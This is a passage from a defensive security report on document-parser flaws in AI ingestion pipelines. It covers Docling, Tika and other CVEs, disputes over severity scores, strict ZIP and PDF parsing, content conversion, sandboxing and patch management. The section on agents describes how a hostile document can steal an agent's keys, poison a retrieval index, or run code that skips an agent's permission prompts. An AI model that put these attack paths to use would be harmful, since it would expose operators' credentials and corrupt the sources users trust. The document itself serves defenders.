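Most of the eight reference flaws arose because Docling let a document refer to files elsewhere on the host. In LaTeX, an author can include another file by naming it, and Docling didn't check that the file was in the document's own folder. The converted text could then contain configuration files or passwords, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44022* (2026). If a file in OpenDocument, the format LibreOffice uses, named an image that wasn't in its archive, Docling looked for the image on the host's disk. Docling also accepts documents in its own JSON format, where a picture could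 refer to a local file in the same way.

With the last two flaws, Docling copied a file into its output only if Pillow could decode it as an image, so a password file would not have appeared. An attacker could still learn whether a particular file existed. GitLab's title for the OpenDocument flaw describes an arbitrary file read, which is broader than what the flaw allowed.

Judging by the version numbers, many of the flaws seem to have been introduced with support for new formats. In each of these cases, the first affected version is probably the one that added the feature.

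| First affected version | Feature | What a hostile document could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.13.0 | US patent files in XML | read files, send requests, exhaust the host | 2.74.0 |
| 2.16.0 | Docling's own JSON format | read image files | 2.131.0 |
| 2.45.0 | archives of digitised books | read files, exhaust the host | 2.91.0 |
| 2.73.0 | LaTeX | read files | 2.91.0 |
| 2.82.0 | HTML displayed in a browser (optional) | run scripts, contact internal services | 2.91.0 |
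| 2.94.0 | TikZ diagrams drawn with Tectonic (optional) | read and write files, sometimes run commands | 2.132.0 |
| 2.107.0 | OpenDocument | read image files | 2.120.3 |

A sender can choose a document's format, so a pipeline that accepts every format Docling supports is exposed to flaws in all of Docling's parsers. These include parsers for patent files and digitised books, which few companies need.

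The OpenDocument flaw is the most telling, because it appeared after Docling had fixed the same mistake elsewhere. Version 2.91.0 fixed the LaTeX parser. OSV's *GHSA-q29v-xc37-wh5m* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the HTML parser, which version 2.94.0 fixed. The new OpenDocument parser didn't check Docling's settings for whether a document could fetch local or remote files. If every parser had to open files through one shared function that checked these settings, a developer adding a parser could hardly have made this mistake by accident.

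Fixes can introduce new flaws. Docling checked web addresses before fetching images, to stop documents from reaching internal services. But the check and the program that fetched the image each looked up the site's location separately, and the two answers could differ. They could also interpret the same address differently, a parser differential like the one that let certificate authorities and browsers read different names. The affected versions start at 2.91.0, so the check probably arrived with that round of repairs. The flaw mattered only if the developer had allowed remote fetching, and version 2.132.0 fixed it. Version 2.131.0 fixed another weakness in an earlier repair, the late check on the number of files in an archive.

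Versions 2.132.0 and later include fixes for 17 of the 18 flaws. The other is an entity expansion flaw in the journal article parser, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-31247* (2026) lists versions up to 2.61.0 as affected.

As with pypdf, the count partly reflects how closely people have examined the code. Ten of the 18 advisories came out on 5 October, which suggests a systematic review. Docling-core has at least three more, including one that let image references expose local files, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44019* (2026). Version 2.74.1 fixed that one.

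### Why severity scores disagree

The published scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws matters most to a pipeline.

| Flaw | What a hostile input can do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tika, XML forms in PDFs | read data, send requests | 8.4, first reported as 10 |
| unstructured, e-mail attachments | write files | 9.8 |
| vLLM, video | run code | 9.8 |
| docling-core, YAML | run code, under two narrow conditions | 8.1 or 9.8 |
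| Docling, patent files | read files, send requests, exhaust the host | 9.4 |
| Docling, LaTeX | read files | 5.5 |
| Docling, OpenDocument | read image files | 7.5 |
| Docling, JSON format | read image files | 4.3 |

Two flaws that expose the same kind of image file have severity scores of 7.5 and 4.3. A flaw that let a LaTeX document read the host's passwords has a lower score than one that let an OpenDocument file read only the host's pictures.

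Part of the explanation is how scorers classify the attacker's route. Apache now rates the Tika flaw at 8.4 and treats the attack as local, as if the attacker were already using the computer. GitHub rated the unstructured flaw at 9.8 and treats that attack as coming over the network. The ratings are otherwise identical, so this choice accounts for the whole difference in score. In a pipeline, both attacks arrive as a file that somebody sends, so the network rating is closer to the truth.

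Early reports rated the Tika flaw even higher. SecurityWeek gave it 10 out of 10 and mentioned that external entity flaws can lead to code execution. Allison's announcement describes only reading data and sending requests, and the Tika advisories don't describe code execution.

The flaw in Docling's patent parser (CVE-2026-44020) has a score of 9.4, which counts as critical, but Red Hat rated it important, the next level down. In Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44020 docling* (2026), Florencio Cano explains that the company calls a flaw critical only if it allows code execution, which this one doesn't. Red Hat chose important because strangers could read protected files and make the service unavailable. OSV's *GHSA-m88r-rg27-5xfg* (2026) also rates the flaw high rather than critical. Red Hat had a direct interest in the rating, since two releases of one of its AI products used a vulnerable version, Docling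 2.73.1, in a pipeline for tuning document retrieval.

Red Hat's definition suits agents poorly, though Red Hat applied it consistently and nobody disputes what the flaw does. If the parser can read a file of passwords, an attacker who obtains that file may not need to run code on the host.

### What an attacker gains inside an agent

An agent needs keys for the model provider, the mail account and whatever databases it searches. Programs commonly keep these keys in configuration files or in environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program when it starts. A flaw that lets a document read files can expose the configuration files. Code running in the agent's process can read both the files and the environment variables. The attacker can then use the accounts from another computer, even after the parser is updated, until someone replaces the keys.

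One Docling flaw could expose API keys and cookies without reading any files. Developers could tell Docling to attach these credentials when it fetched the images for a web page. From version 2.95.0 until 2.132.0, Docling attached them to requests for every image the page named, including images on the page author's own server. Default installations were safe from this flaw because it required the developer to turn on remote fetching and set up the credentials.

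Flaws like the one in Docling's LaTeX parser put a file's contents into the extracted text, which the attacker may never receive. A public conversion service would return that text to the attacker immediately. A document agent might repeat it in a summary or an e-mail reply, or store it in an index where other users could find it. How far this would work depends on the application, and none of the advisories reports a test with an agent.

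Requests from the server are useful to an attacker because many internal services trust any computer on the same network. Often, though, the attacker can't see the response. With Docling's web address flaw, for example, the attacker could see the response only if Docling could decode it as an image or the browser displayed it on the page.

The process that parses documents often also writes to the shared index, a target that ordinary web applications lack. A document with false text adds false passages under its own name, so a user who checks the source may become suspicious. But an attacker who runs code in that process could change passages from the company's own contracts and manuals, and later answers based on them would cite sources that people trust. Fixing the parser would leave the altered passages in place, so the company would have to rebuild the index from the original files.

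With a coding agent, the attacker's code may run on the programmer's own computer, and it doesn't depend on the model following malicious instructions. An agent may need the user's permission to send an e-mail or delete a file, but the attacker's code can do both without it.

### Known attacks

Attackers have exploited a file-writing flaw in MONAI Label, software that uses AI to help doctors label medical images. Jack (2026), in *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968*, reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw lets anyone who can reach the server write files anywhere on it without logging in. It affects every version up to 0.8.5, and Jack advises upgrading to 0.8.8. The case shows only that attackers look for such flaws in AI software, because MONAI Label is not a document parser and the attacker contacts the server directly.

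There is no comparable record for the parser flaws. CISA noted no exploitation of the flaw in unstructured, but it did so less than two hours after the flaw was published, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-64712* (2026). MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) shows that CISA also noted no exploitation of the vLLM flaw a day after its publication. Neither entry is much evidence of what happened later. The Tika entry is more informative because CISA made it six weeks after Apache published the second identifier. By then a working demonstration existed, but CISA knew of no attacks.

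On 18 October 2026, the statistical model EPSS estimated a 0.7% chance that attackers would exploit the unstructured flaw within the next 30 days. That is about average for published vulnerabilities.

Attacks on parsers may also go unnoticed. Lumelsky points out that the YAML flaw could run code without a crash or an obvious error, and the same is probably true of a document that makes the parser copy an extra file into the extracted text. Most pipelines keep no record of which files a parser opened, so their operators would have little to search afterwards.

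## How can input be restricted so that parsing is safer?

The easiest restriction is a format allowlist, a short list of the formats a service accepts. A pipeline that rejects a format isn't exposed to flaws in the code that reads it. Many of Docling's 2026 flaws, for example, were in its support for formats like patent files and digitised books. A company that receives its contracts as PDFs and Word files doesn't need those formats.

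The pipeline has to apply its list of accepted formats early. Docling ran its vulnerable code for digitised books to find out whether an archive contained one, so checking the list after format detection would have been too late. A service that takes only PDFs and Word files could have refused the archive after reading its first few bytes.

### Switching off features

Most formats have features that a given pipeline never uses. Larson recommends that software process obscure archive features only when a developer enables them. Python's ZIP module already refuses archives that span several disks, which hardly anyone makes now. Six of the 18 flaws in Docling could be exploited only if the developer had turned on an option that is off by default.

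Restricting a feature is harder when some people still need it. Tar archives can contain links and file names that lead outside the destination folder, and Python's tar module used to follow them, a path traversal flaw that dates from 2007. Python's developers later added filters that reject or alter dangerous entries, and the strictest filter became the default in Python 3.14. Larson lists four later flaws, one of them critical, that let an archive get around the filters. The developers have fixed all four. Refusing every link would take much less code, but some real packages contain links. Documents seldom arrive in archives that need links, so an ingestion pipeline can probably refuse them all.

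### Rejecting doubtful archives

You and colleagues propose seven mitigation strategies for ZIP's ambiguities. The strict parser that had the fewest disagreements in their tests is a JavaScript library from Ronomon. It refuses an archive if:

- the two descriptions of a packed file differ
- packed files overlap or have unexplained gaps between them
- there is extra data before or after the archive, as in many polyglots
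- a name or link leads outside the destination folder
- the contents expand by a factor of more than 100
- the archive uses encryption, several disks or an unusual compression method

The ban on encryption, multiple disks and unusual compression methods follows an international standard, ISO/IEC 21320-1, which defines a restricted kind of ZIP. Ronomon departs from the standard by accepting an old but still common encoding for file names. The library also refuses archives over 2 GB because weaker programs later in the pipeline may mishandle them. Its developers tested it on several large collections of files but had not yet added automated fuzz tests.

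Before PyPI imposed similar rules on Python packages, it measured how many legitimate files they would block. A wheel, which is a Python package in ZIP form, contains a list of its own files, usually with checksums. Under the packaging standard, installers are supposed to refuse a wheel that doesn't match its list, but Larson found that no popular installer checked. If only one installer had started checking, it would have failed on packages that its competitors still installed.

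PyPI could impose the rules on everyone at once. Larson downloaded the 15,000 most popular projects and tested them for ZIP errors and incorrect file lists.

| Result | Projects |
|---|---|
| No problem with the ZIP format or file list | 13,460 |
| A file missing from the list | 4 |
| The list and the ZIP headers disagree | 2 |
| Duplicate file names | 2 |
| No ZIP files published | 1,532 |

Only 8 (about 0.06%) of the 13,468 projects that published wheels had a problem. PyPI then began rejecting ambiguous archives, according to its *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025). Incorrect file lists were less urgent, so PyPI gave maintainers six months of e-mail warnings and planned to reject archives with this problem from 1 February 2026. In the first weeks, Larson saw more rejected uploads but no major disruption to popular packages.

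Strict checks caused little disruption here partly because Python developers build wheels with packaging tools that already follow the format closely, and a developer whose upload fails sees the error and can rebuild the package. The sample also favoured well-maintained projects, and PyPI knows of more errors among the less popular ones. A company can't assume that its suppliers' invoices are equally tidy, but it can copy the method by running strict checks on the documents it already holds, without blocking any, and counting how many fail.

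A strict check can also reject safe files. In Red Hat's *Large ZIP files trigger spurious possible zip bomb errors*, a 2025 bug report, a user showed that unzip mistook a harmless 5 GB archive for a decompression bomb. Checks can also miss problems if they don't fully account for the format. After Astral made uv compare an archive's two descriptions, GitLab listed further differences in how uv read comments and unusual file names. Astral fixed these in version 0.9.6.

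### Why PDFs are less regular

The nearest equivalent of the PyPI experiment for PDFs gave a very different result. *Caradoc* (Endignoux and Levillain, 2017) describes a strict PDF parser that began at ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. It accepts only PDFs in a restricted form defined by a formal grammar. It also checks that each object has the right type, that the references between objects make sense and that the drawing instructions are well formed. A separate, more lenient mode can first rewrite many ordinary PDFs in the restricted form.

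The researchers collected 10,000 PDFs through random searches on a search engine and ran Caradoc on them with and without this conversion.

| Stage | Original files | Files after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Caradoc could read or convert the file | 1,465 | 9,829 |
| Every object had a type that Caradoc could confirm | 548 | 2,105 |
| The file passed every check | 457 | 1,891 |

A pipeline that used only the strict mode would have refused more than 95% of these files, few of them because they were damaged. Endignoux and Levillain found that 65% of the files contained incremental updates, in which a program saves an edit by adding it to the end of the file. Compressed objects appeared in 37% of files, and objects that nothing referred to appeared in 28%. The standard allows all three, but they make a file harder to interpret, and unreferenced objects can also be used to hide data.

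Most files that failed after conversion weren't faulty either. Caradoc had rules for only some of the types in the standard, so it could check most files only in part. It found definite type errors in 1,575 files, about 16% of those it converted. Some were misspelled field names, which most PDF readers ignore or silently correct. PyPI counted different errors, so 16% and 0.06% aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that difference alone to explain.

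A pipeline could instead accept only PDF/A, the archival version of the format. Trail of Bits' *Two New Tools that Tame the Treachery of Files* (2019) says that PDF/A removes some of PDF's problematic features. But its rules are meant for preservation, and many have little to do with safe parsing. Bitsgalore's *Identification of PDF preservation risks* (2014) reports a test of about 15,000 government PDFs against PDF/A's basic level. In 79.5% of them, the checker found colours without the profile that defines how they should look, which would be enough for a PDF/A-only pipeline to reject them.

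SafeDocs, the DARPA programme on safer document formats, collected millions of PDFs, but its collections don't show how common malformed files are. *Statistical detection of format dialects using the weighted Dowker complex* (2022) describes one dataset in which the organisers wanted equal numbers of good and bad files and included 100,001 of each. The PDF Association describes another with over 1.5 million "unsafe" PDFs, many of them made to break parsers. Some PDFs in Common Crawl, a public web archive, are damaged only because the archive cuts files off at 1 MB, as Digital Corpora's *SAFEDOCS (CC-MAIN-2021-31-PDF-UNTRUNCATED)* explains.

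Parsers disagree about which PDFs are broken. *Topological Differential Testing* (2020) describes a test on 120 PDFs, most of them designed to violate the standard. One group of files opened in mutool, a program from the makers of MuPDF, but the other parsers rejected them. Some of the disagreement was about exactly where a file ended.

### The case for tolerance

People expect damaged files to open. The PDF Association's *Stressful PDF Corpus* contains over 32,500 PDFs that users and developers attached to bug reports for 32 PDF products. Many of them presumably came from people who needed the file and thought the software was at fault. The PDF standard allows PDF readers to rebuild a missing or damaged index. If a supplier's invoice opens in Acrobat but a company's agent refuses it, the company loses time that day, while an attack through a damaged PDF may never come. Some files can't be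 replaced, such as old court records when whoever wrote them can no longer be reached.

These are good reasons to help the user, but weaker reasons to let an extractor guess silently, since nobody can then tell which parts of the text are guesses. The SafeDocs evaluators' good files included invalid PDFs that "could be unambiguously corrected", according to *Statistical detection of format dialects using the weighted Dowker complex*. Caradoc similarly fixes common mistakes but leaves alone any error with several plausible repairs. A pipeline could accept files whose errors can be corrected unambiguously, record what it changed, and send the others to a person or to a slower method that reads page images.

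Deciding which repairs are unambiguous is hard. SafeDocs had PDF experts check the files by hand, which companies won't do for their incoming mail.

### Converting documents to something simpler

Conversion lets a pipeline accept complicated files and still give the extractor simple ones. Caradoc's conversion keeps the document as a PDF, merges the incremental updates and drops unused objects. Endignoux and Levillain think all readers will very probably interpret the structure of the result in the same way. But the lenient parser that reads the original still has to choose how to interpret it, so a person who opens the original may read something different from what the model receives. Giving the converted file to both the person and the model would solve this.

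Content disarm and reconstruction (CDR) is a commercial version of the idea. A CDR product takes a file apart and builds a new one, usually in the same format, from the kinds of content it treats as safe. OPSWAT, which sells a CDR product, says in *Into the Breach* that the product would stop Zombie ZIP because it has to unpack an archive before rebuilding it, and it blocks anything that a standard decompressor can't extract. That seems right, but any extractor that stops on errors would give the same protection against this trick.

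In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Sergey Bratus, who created SafeDocs, calls it an "anti-pattern" to clean a file automatically by scanning for known bad sequences and patching them. Attackers get past such patches and sometimes use them to turn harmless input into an attack, as happened with some of the HTML sanitisers that Klein and Johns tested. His objection applies fully to products that edit the original file in a few places, but less to products that parse the whole file and write a new one. Buyers may find it hard to learn which kind they have.

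Dangerzone, an open-source program from the Freedom of the Press Foundation, restricts input the most. Journalists use it to open documents from strangers. It opens the document in a sandbox without network access, draws each page, and passes out only the pixels. A second step turns the pixels into a new PDF and can add searchable text with OCR.

Raw pixels are about as easy to validate as any format can be. For a page 1,000 pixels wide and 1,400 high, at three bytes per pixel, the pixel data must be exactly 4.2 million bytes long. The format doesn't support scripts, external references or false font tables. The image can still contain visible instructions, though, and OCR will turn them into text.

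| Conversion | Result | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Caradoc | a PDF with a simpler structure | edit history, unused objects, the validity of digital signatures |
| CDR | a new file, usually in the same format | macros, scripts and anything else the product doesn't rebuild |
| Dangerzone | a PDF made of page images, with optional OCR text | headings, tables as data, links, form fields, notes, image descriptions |

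The losses in the last row affect people as well as models. A blind reader loses the headings and image descriptions that a screen reader uses. A spreadsheet becomes a set of pictures without formulas, and OCR may misread a digit in an account number. These losses may be acceptable for an agent that summarises letters from strangers, but an agent that reconciles accounts would need another way to get the numbers.

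None of these methods removes the dangerous parsing step. The converter still has to open the hostile file, often with large programs such as LibreOffice, so an attacker can target the converter instead of the extractor. Dangerzone's sandbox is therefore as important as its conversion to pixels, and many agents wouldn't provide an equivalent sandbox. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four popular open-source agents and found that all of them controlled file access at the same privilege level as they processed input. A converter running inside such an agent could probably access whatever the agent can.

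### Checking once and sharing the result

A pipeline can recognise the whole file, build one parsed result, and give that result to the scanner, the extractor and every later stage. For an archive, this means unpacking it once and letting the scanner and the extractor read the same unpacked files, so neither needs to open the original. Running the parsing library only once also prevents it from giving different results under different settings.

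Waiting for the whole file adds some delay, so uv unpacked archives as they downloaded. An ingestion pipeline usually has the complete document before it starts, so it loses little by waiting. It still needs to limit the time and memory it spends on checking.

If two stages have to unpack the archive separately, they can at least compare the results. Larson describes a checksum from the programming language Go that covers the names and contents of the extracted files and ignores how the archive stored them. Two parsers that extract different files from the same archive would produce different checksums. The checksum doesn't cover links or empty folders.

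Developers can also use differential testing, the method behind *ZipDiff*, to look for differences between parsers in advance. This works even without a specification. For example, *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues that found 497 discrepancies among four assemblers (programs that turn low-level code into machine instructions), which have no official grammar. Differential testing can't prove that no discrepancies remain.

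In the Hacker News discussion of the paper by You and colleagues, the commenter aaviator42 objected that if everyone used the same parser, any bug in it would affect everyone. This is a serious concern for a whole industry. Within one pipeline, however, sharing a parser is usually the better choice, because a second parser adds its own bugs and may interpret the same input differently.

### Generated parsers and memory-safe languages

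Bratus goes further and argues that people should stop writing parsers by hand for systems that need high assurance. Developers would instead describe the format in a machine-readable language and generate the parser from that description. The description must cover the fields and the relations between them, such as the rule that an inner object can't be longer than the one around it. Many specifications put field sizes in tables but explain these relations only in prose. Programmers then tend to check the relations late, in code that is already using the data, which is how shotgun parsing arises.

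SafeDocs produced several tools for restricting input. Hammer needs little beyond an ordinary C setup and can be used from Python and Java. DaeDaLus generates memory-safe parsers in C++ or Haskell, and Parsley combines grammars with rules about how fields relate. The last two give stronger guarantees but depend on less common software. Bratus wrote his advice for makers of military sensor systems, who can often define their own message formats. He supports it with arguments and examples of past flaws rather than a measured drop in vulnerabilities.

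PDF is a much harder case. Trail of Bits recounts an attempt by two researchers, Bogk and Schöpl, to build a formally verified PDF parser in Coq, a tool for checking proofs. They couldn't prove in Coq that a parser following references between objects would ever finish on a malicious file. According to Endignoux and Levillain, they had to add rules against circular references before they could prove their parser correct. Caradoc, a PDF parser written in the memory-safe language OCaml, also had to restrict the format, and even then it covered only part of the standard. ANSSI's *Caradoc* page still describes the software as a beta, and the agency archived the code in 2018. A company that wants a strict PDF parser can learn from Caradoc but probably shouldn't depend on it.

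Memory-safe languages are easier to adopt, since they don't require a new description of the format. They stop a program from reading or writing outside its reserved memory, which would have blocked the overflows in Adobe Reader and in vLLM's video decoder. The flaws found in Python extractors give a rough idea of what remains. None of Docling's 18 flaws was a memory error, and nearly all of pypdf's CVEs concern resource exhaustion. Python also didn't stop pdfminer.six from loading code in a pickle file, or Docling from following a document's references to private files.

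Many Python extractors still pass images to decoders written in C or C++. A team with time to replace only one component should probably replace those decoders. Until then, it can refuse image formats it doesn't need, such as JPEG 2000.

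## How can the damage from a subverted parser be contained?

A pipeline that accepts PDFs and Word files will probably, at some point, run a parser with an undiscovered flaw. Its developers can prepare by running the parser in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach even if an attacker controls that program. If the sandbox allows little enough access, an attacker who takes over the parser gains almost nothing.

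A parser is easier to confine than the agent that uses it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that developers can't set an agent's permissions in advance, because the permissions it needs depend on what the user asks for next. A parser does the same job every time, reading one document and outputting text. It never needs to send an e-mail, so developers can permanently remove that ability.

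### One PDF in an isolated parser

Suppose a supplier's contract arrives as a PDF. An intake program stores the file under a name it generates, without parsing it, and starts a new environment containing the parser, its libraries and a read-only copy of the contract. The environment has no network connection, passwords or keys. The parser can write only to a small scratch folder on the disk, and it runs under time and memory limits.

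The extractor returns its result in a narrow format, such as a list of page numbers with plain text for each page. Before anything else reads the result, a small checker outside the sandbox confirms that the text is well formed, is within a length limit and has no unexpected fields. It rejects any result that fails. The pipeline then destroys the sandbox and creates a new one for the next file.

The checker is a recogniser in the LangSec sense. A recogniser for a list of pages is easy to write, while one that handles every PDF in everyday use is impractical. *The Rule Of 2*, from Chromium's security documentation, recommends the same approach for images. A sandboxed process decodes a complicated PNG file into a plain grid of pixels, and the more privileged process reads only the grid. Dangerzone does this with whole documents.

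Chromium also warns that a well-formed value may still be hostile, such as a file path that leads out of its folder. The parser therefore shouldn't choose file names or index entries. If the intake program assigns the contract an identifier and a separate program writes to the index, a subverted parser can add false passages for that contract but can't alter the passages for other contracts.

| Measure | False text | Exhaustion | Host compromise |
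|---|---|---|---|
| No credentials | no effect | no effect | leaves no keys to steal |
| No network | no effect | no effect | blocks requests to internal services and stops the parser sending data out |
| Read-only file system | no effect | stops a file from filling the disk, if the scratch folder has a limit | stops the attacker from replacing programs |
| New environment for each file | stops one file from affecting the text of the next | removes hung processes and leftover data | removes the attacker's code after each file |
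| Time and memory limits | no effect | limit the cost of each file | little effect |
| Narrow, checked output | rejects malformed text but accepts false text | limits how much text reaches later stages | makes it harder to attack the next program |

Tika's external entity flaw would have done little harm in this design. The parser could still have followed a PDF's reference to another file, but it would have found only the contract and the extractor's software.

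Isolating the parser doesn't protect the model from false text in the document itself. An extractor that uses a PDF's replacement text will return it even from a perfect sandbox and even if it contradicts the visible page, and the checker will accept it. The pipeline still has to compare the extracted text with the rendered page. It should render the page in a second environment, because an attacker who controls the first one could fake both the text and the image.

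### The Rule of 2

Chromium's developers use a rule to decide when code needs a sandbox. Code may have any two of these properties, but not all three: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Unsafe languages, such as C and C++, allow memory errors. Any process that runs under a person's own account has high privilege, since it can do whatever that person can do. The rule appears in *Chromium Docs* and, according to Willison (2025), dates from 2019.

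| Set-up | Untrusted input | Unsafe language | High privilege | Allowed by the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pypdf inside the main application | yes | no | yes | yes |
| LibreOffice converting strangers' files under a user's account | yes | yes | yes | no |
| An image decoder written in C, inside a sandbox | yes | yes | no | yes |

Code written in a safe language still counts as unsafe if it only wraps unsafe code. Chromium, for example, treats an Android image class as unsafe because its Java interface wraps C++. By the same reasoning, a Python extractor that passes images to a C decoder breaks Chromium's rule if it runs with high privilege.

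The rule is too lenient for ingestion pipelines because it mainly targets memory errors. That focus makes sense for a browser like Chromium, where only about 5 of the 130 public critical bugs as of March 2019 were not obviously due to memory corruption. But none of the 18 Docling flaws was a memory error. A pure Python extractor running in the main application satisfies the rule but may still copy a password file into its output. It seems better to treat the rule as a minimum and sandbox every extractor that opens strangers' files.

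Even Chromium doesn't follow the rule everywhere. Its networking process on Windows is written in C++, handles untrusted data, and doesn't run in a sandbox by default. Chromium's developers have considered giving each website its own networking process. They expect this to make a successful attack much less severe, but the browser would need many more processes.

### What does isolation cost?

An ingestion pipeline can isolate a parser in several ways, which differ mainly in how much of the host's software the parser can still reach. The most important part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and the network. Programs get access to these through system calls.

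| Method | How it works | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | the kernel refuses access to certain files, networks or system calls | usually very small | the parser still uses the host's kernel |
| Container | the parser gets its own view of files, processes and networks | usually small | the parser still uses the host's kernel |
| gVisor | a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, handles most system calls | system calls at least 2.2 times slower in a 2019 test | slow for programs that open many files |
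| Firecracker | the parser runs in a small virtual machine with its own kernel | about 125 milliseconds to start, and under 5 MB of extra memory | more work to set up and run |
| RLBox | one library runs in a restricted part of a program's memory | a minor effect on page loading in Firefox | developers have to adapt the code that calls the library |

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that opening and closing files was up to 216 times slower in gVisor than in ordinary containers. gVisor's developers have since reworked how it handles files, so that number is probably out of date. The slowdown would matter most while a Python extractor starts, since Python opens many small files to load its libraries.

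Firecracker's figures come from its developers at Amazon, who built it to run many customers' programs on shared computers. They don't include the memory the extractor needs or the time it takes to load. In Li's tests, the extractor markitdown took 63 milliseconds per file, and Prism's render oracle took 12 seconds. Starting a new virtual machine for each file would add 125 milliseconds, which would triple markitdown's total but add only 1% to the render oracle's. A service can avoid this delay by starting machines before files arrive and using each one once.

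University researchers and Mozilla built RLBox so that Firefox could confine individual libraries, such as a font or image decoder, without running each one in a separate process. It requires C++ programmers to check data from the library before they use it. Most document pipelines are Python programs, for which a separate process would be easier.

For files from strangers, gVisor or a small virtual machine seems worth the overhead, because a flaw in the host's kernel could let an attacker escape an ordinary container. But a plain container without network access or keys is still far better than parsing in the main application. Developers have to remove both themselves. A Docker container, for example, has network access by default.

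### Where do products parse files?

AI companies document where model-written code runs more thoroughly than they document where text is extracted from uploads. In 2025, OpenAI's documentation described its code interpreter as running in a sandboxed virtual machine, and Anthropic described its code execution tool as running in a container without internet access. Those descriptions cover a script that a model writes to open a spreadsheet, but not the extraction that happens before the model receives anything. Li found that vendors leave this earlier extraction undocumented.

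Developers who use frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex usually have to isolate the parser themselves. The simple loaders in these frameworks call a library such as pypdf directly, so the parser runs in the same process as the application and can reach the same keys. Apache Tika can parse in a separate process, which helps when a parser hangs, but if that process runs under the same account it can still read the same files, so the developer has to restrict it further.

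A coding agent may run a parser on the programmer's own computer, under the programmer's account. By late 2025, OpenAI's Codex by default blocked the commands it ran there from using the network and from changing files outside certain folders. Anthropic's Claude Code offered a similar sandbox as an option. Both relied on operating-system restrictions, and their usual settings still let commands read most of the disk. A subverted parser could therefore read a password file. With the network blocked, it couldn't send the passwords anywhere itself, but it could put them in the output that the model reads. These settings change often, so the current ones may differ.

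General-purpose agents such as OpenClaw, which run in an environment the user controls, tend to have wider access. Nvidia's NemoClaw, one of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, puts an existing agent inside a sandbox. This protects the rest of the computer, but a parser in the same sandbox may still reach whatever the agent needs for its work, so the parser needs its own sandbox within the larger one.

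A programmer can have an agent open a stranger's document in a disposable container or virtual machine that doesn't include the programmer's home folder.

### The Tika update that missed its target

Isolation limits the damage, but someone still has to replace the flawed parser. Replacing it can go wrong even when a team acts on the advisory.

Apache distributes Tika as several modules that developers can install separately. Its August 2025 advisory named only the PDF module, but the fix was in tika-core. According to OSV, anyone who updated the PDF module without also updating tika-core to 3.2.2 or later was still vulnerable. Installation tools normally fetch a matching core, so this mismatch probably occurred mostly in projects that had pinned the tika-core version themselves.

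The first advisory also left out tika-parsers, the module that contained the PDF parser in Tika's 1.x releases. Someone who searched a 1.x system for the module named in the advisory would have found nothing and could reasonably have concluded that the system was safe. Apache published a corrected list of affected modules on 4 December 2025, more than three months after the fix.

Teams can reduce this risk with an inventory of all the software they run, often called a software bill of materials (SBOM). It lists each component and its version, including indirect dependencies, which other packages installed. A developer who chose unstructured might find pdfminer.six in the list, and one who chose Docling might find PyYAML. The team can automatically check the list against new advisories. An inventory would have let a team find every old copy of tika-core within minutes of Apache's second advisory,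 though it wouldn't have corrected the first.

The inventory has to describe the finished system, because some parsers don't come from the developer's package list. For example, a list of Python packages would omit libheif, a C++ library for the HEIC photos that many phones take. *HEIF Heist*, a page on research by the security company Hacktron, explains that libheif is usually installed with something else, such as the image program ImageMagick or a ready-made container image.

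A fix may also fail to reach the people who need it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Von der Backport-Lücke zum OpenAI-Konto*, describes a libheif flaw (CVE-2026-32882) that became public in May 2026. Version 1.22.0 fixes it, but in July two current versions of Debian, a widely used form of Linux, still supplied older, vulnerable copies, so an administrator who installed every Debian update would still have been exposed. Hacktron's researchers found the flaw in OpenAI's user forum, which ran on software built on Debian.

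Developers sometimes repair a project's main code but leave the fix out of versions that people use. Bressers (2026) notes in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* that these gaps used to be very hard to find and are now very easy to find, which helps both defenders and attackers.

An automatic check of version numbers may also report flaws that Linux distributors have already fixed, because they often repair an old version of a library without adopting the new version number. An inventory also doesn't show whether a pipeline uses the vulnerable function. For example, it could have shown Docling users whether they had an old PyYAML, but not whether they loaded saved documents from strangers.

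### How quickly do patches have to arrive?

AI systems are now finding many flaws in the software that opens documents. On 16 November 2026, LibreOffice's developers announced a batch of flaws fixed in versions 26.2.7 and 26.8.2. LibreOffice's *Security Advisories* credit Claude with finding five of the first eight listed. Anthropic used agents to search the code, and the security company Ada Logics checked and reported the results.

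Some of these flaws matter to pipelines that use LibreOffice to convert old Word files. One allowed macros (small programs stored in a document) to run when LibreOffice opened an HTML file, regardless of LibreOffice's security settings. Another let certain form controls lead to code execution. A few others wouldn't be triggered during an automatic conversion because they depend on a person pressing a shortcut or sending an e-mail. LibreOffice is also a very large program written in an unsafe language, so it is a good candidate for its own sandbox.

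Finding possible flaws is now easier than checking and fixing them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Volunteers would otherwise have had to sort through the raw findings.

Attackers are getting faster as well. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Developers often keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix, and this ability makes that secrecy less useful. Hacktron reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the time to develop an attack on an image service to between one and three days. The company sells AI-assisted security research and benefits from attention to such results, but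 it also notes that some attempts succeeded only after thousands of uploads. It recommends libheif 1.23.2 or later and, for services that must accept these images, short-lived sandboxes.

In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September in its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026). The attackers used automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

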